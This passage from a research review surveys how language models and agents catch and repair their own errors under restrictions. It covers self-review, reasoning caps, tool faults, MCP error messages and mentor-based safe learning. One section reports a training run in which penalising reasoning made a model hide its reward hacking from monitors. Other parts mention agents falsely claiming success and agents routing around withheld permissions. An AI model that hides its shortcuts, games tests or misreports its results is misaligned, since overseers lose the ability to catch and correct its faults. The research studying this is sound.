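| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 97% of the puzzles on the first attempt and all of them after review. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the multiple-choice expert questions. On review, it corrected about one in six of its wrong answers but changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. Some of the corrections may have been lucky guesses.

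Stav and colleagues found the same pattern in a large collection of reasoning tasks. Two other language models rated how easy each task's answers were to verify, and review helped more on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). Review helped little or did harm when the task was recommending films. The study did not compare review with a majority vote, so some of the gain might have come from extra computation. Google released Gemini 4 after the study, and a stronger model may do better on the expert questions.

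Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

where a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that review repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils. It follows that review helps only if a is below r/(r + h). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. The break-even point is then about 87%, and because the model started at 89%, review made it slightly worse. A model that is usually right needs to be very careful about changing its mind.

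Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, though not every model on every task. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. BoolQ's reading questions need no outside facts when the passage is supplied, but a reader has no mechanical procedure for confirming a "yes", so having the evidence is not always enough to correct an answer. Stronger instructions to change the answer made the results worse, adding more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

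A trained classifier that decides when to ask for a revision can avoid some of this damage. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise. On a causal reasoning test, however, a classifier blocked every useful revision by another model, whose accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory.

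Better answers also don't prove that a model recognised its errors. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, told small models to avoid stereotypes and toxic language. On questions about age, Mistral-7B's rate of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0%. But the right answer to every question was that the text did not say, so a model could improve by choosing "unknown" more often. The model also reduced the toxicity of its responses more often than it correctly picked the less toxic of two responses it had written.

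For the date function, checking whether 2029 is a leap year is like solving one of the logic puzzles. Checking the renewal date in a private contract is harder than answering an expert question, because the model has probably never seen the contract.

### Shorter reasoning

Operators often cap the length of a model's reasoning to save money, which leaves the model less room to reconsider its answers. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of a short extension by stopping models partway through a problem, recording the current answer and then allowing 256 more tokens of reasoning. When a wrong answer had matched fewer than half of the model's recent answers, the extra tokens led to the right one 31.3% of the time for a Qwen3 model and 27.9% for a DeepSeek model. When it had matched all of them, the figures were 10.3% and 5.4%. A short extension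 therefore helps mostly with errors when the model's answers have been changing. The stable errors may also come from harder problems, so their stability may not be why they are harder to correct.

A tight cap on tokens can also reverse which way of checking works best. In *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025), models were given a note that was sometimes false, and they either reviewed it in general terms or checked it against its source. With 64 tokens, checking the source scored 19.4 percentage points lower than a general review for one model and 33.3 points lower for another. With 160 tokens, the differences shrank to 3.5 and 15.0 points. Checking the source was the more careful method but needed more tokens, so an operator who tested only the short reviews would have rejected it.

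The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar result for overall accuracy. On a test with images, the model scored 68.9% without thinking, 61.6% with a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, and 76.0% with a limit of about 16,000. Cutting the model's thinking short can evidently make it less accurate than not thinking at all, although this experiment did not track whether the model was repairing errors.

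Some developers train models to reason more briefly by subtracting points for length. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that a simple penalty cut a small Llama model's average response on GSM8K from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a more selective penalty shortened responses without lowering average accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a length penalty averaged 45.7% across six tests and used about 6,600 tokens per problem. With a penalty that adapted to individual steps, it averaged 46.5% and used about 4,400 tokens. A fixed penalty per step reduced the length to about 2,900 tokens but lowered accuracy to 42.7%. Much of a long chain of thought is apparently padding, but it is difficult to remove without also removing the checks.

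More reasoning is not always better. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares ways to use additional tokens on mathematics problems. Telling a model to verify its attempt worked better than letting it continue, but setting a higher token limit from the start used computing most efficiently. An operator with a fixed computing budget might therefore do better to let the model finish its first attempt than to cut it short to leave tokens for a review.

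### Penalties on the content of reasoning

A restriction can also apply to what a model writes while it reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, such as making a date function return whatever the test expects. Open discussion of them fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

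*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not produce a released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so the penalty did not stop the behaviour it was meant to discourage. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop discussing them in the first run.

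If the model took 100 shortcuts early in training and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise, it would have failed to mention about 11 of them at first and about 46 at the end. Anyone relying on its reasoning to find the shortcuts would have missed about four times as many, even though the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is based on hacking-related wording, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still disclosed.

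These figures measure disclosure, so they don't show that the model stopped noticing its shortcuts. It could recognise one without writing about it. Researchers could check by asking the model afterwards which tests it had exploited, or by looking for signs of recognition in its internal state, as others have done for arithmetic errors. The penalty may also have weakened self-monitoring, since a model cannot reread a doubt it never wrote down, but this experiment doesn't test that.

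The harm to other people's ability to correct the model is clearer. A reviewer who reads "I'll just return the date the test wants" can reject the patch before any customer receives a wrong bill. If the model writes nothing, the reviewer has to find the fault in the code or wait for it to fail. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

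## What agents do when tools are missing or misleading

An agent with tools doesn't have to rely on reasoning alone, but a tool can stop working, disappear or return a wrong value. Suppose the subscription agent looks up the date a customer joined. It gets an error message if the lookup times out or the operator has withdrawn it, but it sees no sign of a problem if the lookup returns 28 February for a customer who joined on 29 February.

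### Explicit and silent failures

Kraishan compared agents' responses to these kinds of failure. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In each trial, a program between the agent and its tools caused either no fault or one, usually early on. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit error messages. To create a silent error, the program let the call succeed but altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred.

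A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input included the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same agent model.

| Condition | Treated result as a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
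|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem at nearly the same rate for every type of error. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing much about the task, but to catch a silent error it has to compare the result with what it expected and notice, for example, that a car now has more fuel than its tank can hold.

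The 58.8% for silent errors probably overstates how many the agents noticed, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call succeeded. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when they missed a real error, they noticed about 44% of the silent errors and 88% of the explicit ones. But an agent that noticed an error and didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

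### Losing a tool

Even without faults, two runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, so that figure is the baseline for measuring recovery. A missing tool clearly lowered agreement, but timeouts, renamed parameters and silent errors lowered it by no more than chance could explain.

The best comparison for a missing tool is a renamed parameter, which leaves the tool usable. Both faults affected a tool from the task's reference solution, typically at the fifth step, and agents noticed each 91.2% of the time. The 19-point difference in recovery must therefore come from what happened afterwards, when agents with a missing tool had to find another way to finish the task.

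Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, since no agent could have reached the same end state if no other tool could do the same job. Kraishan also removed tools that agents needed for the task itself, and agents got an error message when they tried to use one. Removing a test runner instead takes away a way of noticing errors, and the agent may get no message at all when its code is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that agents readily notice a missing tool, but not that they would still notice their own mistakes without a tool for checking their work.

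The 60.4% recovery rate after silent errors could also include trials in which the agent never caught the error, because the program altered only what the agent saw, not the underlying records. If the subscription agent read the wrong joining date and gave it to the customer, the database would still be correct and the trial could count as recovered.

Within each type of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often than those that didn't. The difference disappears when all the faults are combined (55.6% recovered after noticing, 55.7% without noticing), because silent errors were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from. The association within fault types weakened when Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, and it could then have been due to chance.

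### More reasoning and a reminder to check

Kraishan tested whether longer deliberation helps an agent notice that a tool has misled it, using three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had one model that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. On the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models treated results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the other models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often.

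The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and smallest for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. The reasoning models might also have noted some problems in their private reasoning without mentioning them afterwards. Three pairs are too few to generalize about reasoning models, and the 2,048-token budget was small. But the result is a reason not to choose the reasoning version of a model on the assumption that it will be more careful with its tools.

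Kraishan also added a line to the two Claude models' instructions, telling them to check briefly after each call whether the result matched what they expected. This had almost no effect. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both within chance, and detection of silent errors fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which a short warning did help models detect silent errors. Those models only had to judge one result on request, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to follow. Training may work better than a reminder, judging by the results of a method called PALADIN on explicit errors.

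### Errors that agents repaired by themselves

Kraishan's agents had to deal with faults someone else had introduced. Duan and colleagues instead catalogued errors that agents made themselves, about half of which the agents repaired.

When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. They typically recognised an error about one step after making it. Of the desktop errors they recognised and later repaired, they fixed 73.3% within two steps of recognising them. The slowest repair took 78 steps.

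Three models worked on the desktop tasks. The last column covers only the tasks on which all three made errors.

| Model | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Errors repaired on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as its predecessor and repaired a larger share of them. On the web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 repaired only 32.8% of its errors, but its results are hard to compare with the Claude results because it ran in a different program and the records had no screenshots.

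After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Some types of error may also be easier to repair, which would make both the first and later repairs more likely. In these cases, the first repair had not stopped the agent from making the same type of error again.

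Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had repaired every error, but only 18.0% when they had repaired some and 20.6% when they had repaired none. Agents probably leave more errors unrepaired on harder tasks, so the repairs may not account for the whole difference.

Nobody restricted these agents, so the study doesn't measure the effect of restrictions, but it suggests that the agents depend heavily on being able to try again. The agent that typed an airport into the browser's address bar recovered by reopening the airline's site. If an operator had allowed it to load the site only once, it could have recognised the mistake but been unable to fix it.

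### Advice that an agent cannot follow

Sometimes an agent has the tool it needs but doesn't use it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Developers often wrote these tools' error messages for other developers, who can open a terminal or change a configuration file, but an agent may only be able to call the tools.

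Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how agents respond to error messages written for developers. They ran simulated tasks up to a tool call, made the call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. They tested five OpenAI models on 168 scenarios, with six messages per scenario and three attempts per message, for a total of 15,120 trials.

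In one set of 24 scenarios, the agent's login had expired. The agent had a login tool and had used the right credentials earlier in the conversation, so it could log in again and repeat the call. One error message gave only the cause of the failure. Another added "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", a terminal command the agent couldn't run. In a separate test, GPT-6 Luna deleted this advice before the agent saw the message. The table shows how often each model recovered.

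| Model | Cause only | Cause and terminal command | Command deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 85% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 82% |

The agents had the same tools in every column, so one sentence of unusable advice made them give up on repairs they could have made. Deleting that sentence raised recovery by an average of 37.5 points. Replacing the command with the name of the login tool worked about as well, and recovery averaged 84%.

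GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, lost the most. In 48 of its 68 failed trials with the command, it left the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, and they cite OpenAI's guidance that Astra can stop where a developer would have wanted it to continue. But five models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and the small GPT-6 Luna lost less than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

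The message mattered much less when the error was in the agent's own call, such as an amount in the wrong format. In those cases, recovery stayed within four points of its level with the bare message "Operation failed." The agent could see what it had sent and work out what was wrong. It depended on the message only when the cause lay outside the call, because it then had no other evidence.

More accurate error messages did not always help. When a service had received too many requests, agents recovered in 59% of trials after the message "Operation failed." but in only 5% when the message gave the real cause. After the vague message, they often tried again, which worked. Adding "Wait before retrying." raised recovery only to 6%, since the agents had no clock and mostly ended their turn. A message with instructions to wait a few seconds and call a named tool again raised recovery to 88%. However,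 the simulation accepted an immediate second call, which a real service might have rejected.

Giving up can also be the right response. When a message said the agent lacked permission, no agent recovered unless the message also suggested logging in again. Xu and Wu count these trials as failures because a new login would have restored the permission. But an operator who deliberately withholds a permission wants the agent to stop and ask, and an agent that treats every refusal as a fault to work around would be harder to restrict.

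Xu and Wu also surveyed 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. Of the 67 messages about credentials that suggested a next step, 62 suggested one that required a terminal, a configuration change or a web page. The server offered a tool that could have made the repair in only 12 of those cases. In most of the others, the agent's best option may have been to hand the problem to a person.

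The agents in the experiment never had a terminal, so it doesn't measure the effect of the restriction itself. It shows that a restricted agent can lose more than its missing tools if the text it reads is written as though it had them. An operator can avoid some of this loss by changing the messages, without granting new permissions.

### Coding agents that may not run code

The most direct way to measure a restriction's effect is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and compare the results. The comparison by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to an ablation of the ability to run code. The share of bugs the two commercial agents fixed was 1.25 percentage points lower when they were told not to run the projects' tests.

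That small difference is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Claude Code fixed 15 bugs only when it could run code, and 11 others only when it couldn't. For Codex, the numbers were 6 and 5. Some of this is chance, since an agent may succeed once and fail the next time under identical conditions. Test results may also have sometimes misled the agents. Execution didn't clearly help with more complicated bugs either. In one set, 13 bugs needed changes in at least four places. Claude Code fixed 6 of them without execution and 3 with it, though the sample is very small.

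Claude Code also didn't fully obey the instruction. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug, and about half of those attempts produced a pass or fail result. The version in which Lin and colleagues blocked the commands is therefore important. In that version, the loss was four points.

A weaker model did better when allowed one test run than when allowed none or an unlimited number. OpenCode, an open-source agent running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fixed 15.5% of the bugs when limited to one run and 10% in each of the other two cases. With unlimited runs, test output filled up the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once, and the agent more often finished without producing a patch.

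In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told two models not to write new test files. Kimi K2 Thinking then fixed 304 of 500 bugs, down from 317, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner fixed 291, down from 300. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a loss of about six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests and check small pieces of code, so they lost only part of their external feedback.

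Chen and colleagues' analysis of the test files suggests why losing them did little harm. The files contained more commands to print values than checks that would fail if a value was wrong. For example, a test might print "1 March" and leave the agent to notice that the contract requires 28 February. An error that a check would have made explicit is then silent, and Kraishan's agents often missed silent errors.

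Removing tools makes little difference if the agent can do the same things with those that remain. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all of an agent's tools with a single one for running code. Success rates for Claude Code and Codex changed by less than three points on both bug repairs and computation tasks. The agents could still read files, edit them and run tests by writing short programs.

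Running code mattered much more in *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to check that something is correct. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that investigates its failures and revises its own methods over several rounds. When the system could form hypotheses about a failure but not run anything to test them, its final success rate fell by 7.8 points on problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and by 26.2 points in a second domain. Erasing its record of past investigations between rounds lowered the rates by 10.3 and 22.5 points, so keeping the results mattered about as much as obtaining them. The system may have depended more on running code because it had to discover the causes of its failures, whereas the bugs in Lin and colleagues' study came with written descriptions.

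Other experiments suggest that feedback from running code catches some kinds of error better than others. In *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a system translated programs from one language to another. Without feedback from an automatic checker, the share of programs that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into runnable form, fell by 11 percentage points. The share that also worked correctly fell by only 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A program that fails to compile produces an error message, but one that compiles and computes the wrong date may not.

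*FactReview* (2026) comes closer to measuring missed errors. It describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, partly by running the papers' code. On 28 papers with code, removing the code-running step raised the rate at which the system wrongly supported a claim from 6.5% to 8.0%. But these were other people's errors, and a system may be worse at finding its own.

Reasoning can replace some of the feedback from testing small programs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes models that learned to predict a program's behaviour and used their predictions in place of real test results. On competitive programming problems, their success rates stayed within 2.5 points of those with real feedback in all eight comparisons. These programs are short and self-contained, so a model can work out their behaviour from the code. It can't simulate a bank's server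 this way without knowing details such as how the server handles 29 February.

Removing an agent's reasoning steps while keeping its tests can do more damage than banning tests did in Lin and colleagues' study. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), a coding agent had to think through what the code would do at each stage of a repair. When these steps were removed but the tests were kept, the agent's success rate fell from 68% to 53%. Nearly half of the loss came from the final stage, where the agent normally worked out the inputs and expected results before writing its tests; running a test helps little if the agent hasn't first worked out the right answer.

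### The experiment that is still needed

None of these ablations cleanly measures how many of their own errors agents catch with and without the ability to run code. Most count finished repairs. An agent barred from running code may fix just as many bugs because it rarely needed to correct itself, because it corrected itself by rereading, or because its tests didn't expose its mistakes even when it could run them.

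A cleaner experiment would save a copy of the agent's first complete patch, before it had run any tests, and evaluate that copy with hidden tests. The agent would then continue, either with execution allowed or with it blocked by software rather than by an instruction. Researchers could count how many wrong first patches the agent recognised, how many it repaired and how many correct ones it broke. They would also need to count false alarms on correct patches, as Kraishan did. The agent might write its first patch more carefully if it knew it couldn't run tests, so some runs should reveal the restriction only after that patch.

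The tasks should include bugs that cause an error message and bugs that silently return a wrong result, and some tasks should not describe the fault. Running each condition several times would separate the effect of the restriction from ordinary variation between runs.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most of these. Claude Code's results with and without execution differed on 13% of Lin and colleagues' bugs. At that rate, researchers would need to test about 640 bugs under both conditions for an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point drop in the repair rate. Detecting a similar drop in the rate of errors caught would take more bugs, because only those where the first patch was wrong would count.

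## Training designs that keep error correction under restriction

Developers who forbid an agent from experimenting on live systems can still prepare it for errors before release. They can train it to ask for help, repair failed tool calls or retract its own drafts. They can also let it practise in a simulation or teach it to recognise when it should not answer.

### Asking a mentor instead of exploring

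Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them has to gamble, and the traps theorem described earlier shows how badly continued gambling can end. If the agent can instead ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that shows it what to do, it can learn which action is better without trying either one itself.

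One algorithm for this comes from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Suppose the subscription agent must choose between 28 February and 1 March for each renewal, and describes each renewal by a few numbers, such as its length and start date. It begins with a set of candidate policies, all with equal weight. For each renewal, it does the following:

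1. It draws a date at random, in proportion to the weights of the policies that favour each date. Say it draws 1 March.
2. It measures how far this renewal is from the most similar stored case in which the mentor chose 1 March.
3. If the distance is above a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, uses the mentor's date and stores the case.
4. Otherwise, it uses 1 March.
5. Now and then, at random, it also asks what the mentor would have done, and divides the weight of every policy that disagrees by about 2.7.

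The random questions limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the damage when it does. The check works only under an assumption called *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding disaster after action a in situation s, and m(s) the mentor's action there. Then

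$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

for some constant L. If the agent's proposals differ from the mentor's choices R times on average, its total added risk is at most LεR. With Lε at 0.01% and R at 20, that is 0.2%.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. However, the number of requests for help can grow as fast as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 requests with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Starting from existing records could reduce these numbers.

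The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and measures similarity perfectly. If its description of a renewal leaves out the bank, a renewal at an unfamiliar bank will look familiar, and the agent won't ask.

Finally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), showed what can happen otherwise. In its worst case, situations fall into a huge number of small groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but if each has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of avoiding one over 10,000 wrong guesses is less than 0.005%. Unless the agent keeps asking, disaster is nearly certain, even though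 its mentor would never cause one.

### When the mentor is wrong or slow

The 2025 algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes a reward. If the mentor wrongly believes that renewals belong on 1 March, the agent will learn the same mistake and have no way to detect it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) allows for an advisor who often chooses badly, provided the advisor never enters a trap and always has some chance of choosing the best action. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, samples one, and follows the best plan under it. It takes an action only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise the action might be a trap, so the agent lets the advisor act instead.

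In the long run, this agent does almost as well as possible, so it can learn to drop an advisor's wasteful habits, such as running every test twice. But it can't correct an advisor who sometimes does irreversible harm, because it takes the advisor's willingness to do something as evidence that the action is safe.

The agent described by Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, can also outperform its mentor. It considers the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor might do much better, and always defers when its own worst case is zero reward. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, and the agent eventually chooses the 1-point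 action more than half the time.

Its caution comes from an argument that reverses the traps theorem. For any event that has never happened, the agent can model a world just like its own, except that reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Only the event itself could refute that possibility. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never be the first to cause the event, if the event is simple enough for its models to recognise. But the agent treats harmless novelties the same way, which hinders self-correction. If the bank adds a safe refund button, the agent may avoid it until the mentor happens to press it.

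Computing this agent's beliefs is intractable except in very simple settings. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the rules, though their agent is also a mathematical ideal. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a huge loss is possible. If that loss is 1,000 points and the agent sees a 1% chance that a new scheme will cause it, the scheme is worth about −9 at best, so the agent prefers familiar plans. When even its best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step.

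Mentors also take over at random for a while, so the agent sees good strategies it would not have tried. These periods slowly become rarer. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem leaves mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 26% around step one billion.

All four designs assume that the mentor responds immediately. If a renewal is due tonight and the mentor doesn't answer until Monday, the proofs don't cover what the agent does in the meantime. The 2024 paper suggests that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

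### Training on failures and repairs

Kraishan found that reminding agents to check their tools' results made almost no difference. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to handle failures. They took tasks from ToolBench, a collection of problems that require tools, and introduced faults such as timeouts, rejected logins and garbled output. They cut each record off at the first failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation that diagnosed the problem, then either retried the call, changed it, switched tools, or stopped and explained why.

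This produced more than 50,000 records. About 80% contained failures, and the rest were successful runs, which helped the models keep their ordinary skill with tools. The training gave extra weight to the repair steps. In use, the agent also compares each failure with a bank of more than 55 examples and applies the repair listed for the closest match. The table shows the share of failures each model recovered from.

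| Model | Original | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without the example bank | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Much of the improvement came from the example bank. Without it, Llama did no better than when trained only on successful runs, although the other three models still beat that baseline by 29 to 40 points. Ready-made repairs can also help an untrained agent. When a second model checked Gemma's tool calls and chose from a prepared list of repairs, recovery reached 76.3%.

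The models also falsely claimed success less often. Gemma originally did so after 71% of failures, and PALADIN cut this to 17%. An accurate report lets someone else try to repair a fault that the agent can't.

It is less clear how well PALADIN handles unfamiliar faults. Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates above 79% on kinds of error missing from the example bank, but these rates match the main results to one decimal place, so they may not be separate evidence. The agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on tools absent from the training data. Most of the remaining failures involved logins or results spread over several pages, which work differently from tool to tool.

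The example bank helps little with silent errors, because the agent has no failure to look up. A tool might, for instance, return 28 February for a customer who joined on 29 February.

PALADIN's faults also come from the tools rather than the model. *MENTOR* (2026) instead trains a model on its own failures in mathematics and programming. A method like DeepSeek-R1's scores each attempt against the group's average, so if all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them. MENTOR's method diagnoses the mistake behind the failures and gives the model a hint to guide its next attempts. This beat earlier methods on hard problems. Two attempts at writing a hint worked better than one or three, since a single hint might be poor and a third often added noise. Like DAgger, the method trains on situations that the learner's own mistakes create, but it still needs a program that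 can check the answers.

### Taking back a draft

A language model normally can't delete what it has written, so an early mistake stays in its context and can affect everything that follows. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues introduced a special token that a model can produce to discard its answer so far and start again. They trained models on examples that contain an unsafe beginning, then the token, then a safe answer. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers fell from 6.1% to 1.5%.

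The token adds to the model's action space, but it only lets the model change its own text. It makes revising easier, but the model still has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose 20% of first drafts are wrong, and the model discards 60% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the right ones. If second drafts are also wrong 20% of the time, the final error rate is 11.2%. If the model discarded right and wrong drafts equally often, the rate would stay at 20%. Starting again also helps little if the model has misread the contract.

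The agents in *Search, Fail, Recover* backtrack through reasoning steps in a similar way. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to actions by letting an agent reconsider and replace a proposed action before carrying it out. In a simulated household, for example, an agent that has to put two newspapers in a drawer is holding one and proposes to pick up the other. It then reconsiders and goes to the drawer instead, because it must put down the first newspaper before it can pick up the second.

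An operator could allow this kind of undo even for an agent with no other permissions, but it works only until the action takes effect. For example, the agent can withdraw a draft e-mail but not one that a customer has already read.

### Practising in simulation

In a simulator, an agent can detect a failure, try a repair and confirm that it works, as many times as its developers' resources allow. As with the sandbox described earlier, the value of what the agent learns depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the real environment. Kosoy points out that for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, a simulation may miss important details of the physical world.

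PALADIN shows how a simulator could teach a harmful repair. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the repairs and graded the results, so a mistaken assumption could have passed through all three stages. One of the standard repairs is to retry after a timeout, which is sensible when the first call never ran. But if a bank charged the customer and failed only to send the confirmation, a retry will charge the customer again unless the bank recognises the repeated request. Retrying always looks safe in a simulator where timed-out calls never go through.

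More practice in the same simulator won't expose this error. If an agent completes 3,000 simulated renewals without a double charge, its developers can be about 95% confident that it double-charges in fewer than 0.1% of simulated renewals, but they have learned nothing about how the real bank handles timeouts.

Robotics researchers often use *domain randomisation*, which means training an agent in many versions of a simulator with different settings. If half of the simulated banks complete the charge before a timeout and half don't, an agent that always retries will double-charge customers in half the cases. It can learn to check the payment record first, if the simulator provides one. Lampinen and colleagues' agents similarly learned to investigate a new system before acting on it. But the developers have to think of the variation. If every simulated bank accepts 29 February as a renewal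 date, the agent won't learn what to do when a real one rejects it.

Developers can look for such gaps without letting the agent act, by comparing the simulator's predictions with records of real payments. The records must include the relevant cases, and records of leap-day payments may be scarce.

### When to answer, reflect, look something up or abstain

An agent that reconsiders every action or consults documents at every step wastes time and may change correct answers to wrong ones. Qiao and colleagues used a method called KnowSelf to train agents to decide when they need help. To create the training data, they asked an untrained agent for the next step in a task and compared its answer with the correct one. If the answer was right, they labelled the situation as easy. If it was wrong, they asked the agent to think again, then labelled the situation as needing reflection if the second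 answer was right and as needing outside knowledge if it was wrong.

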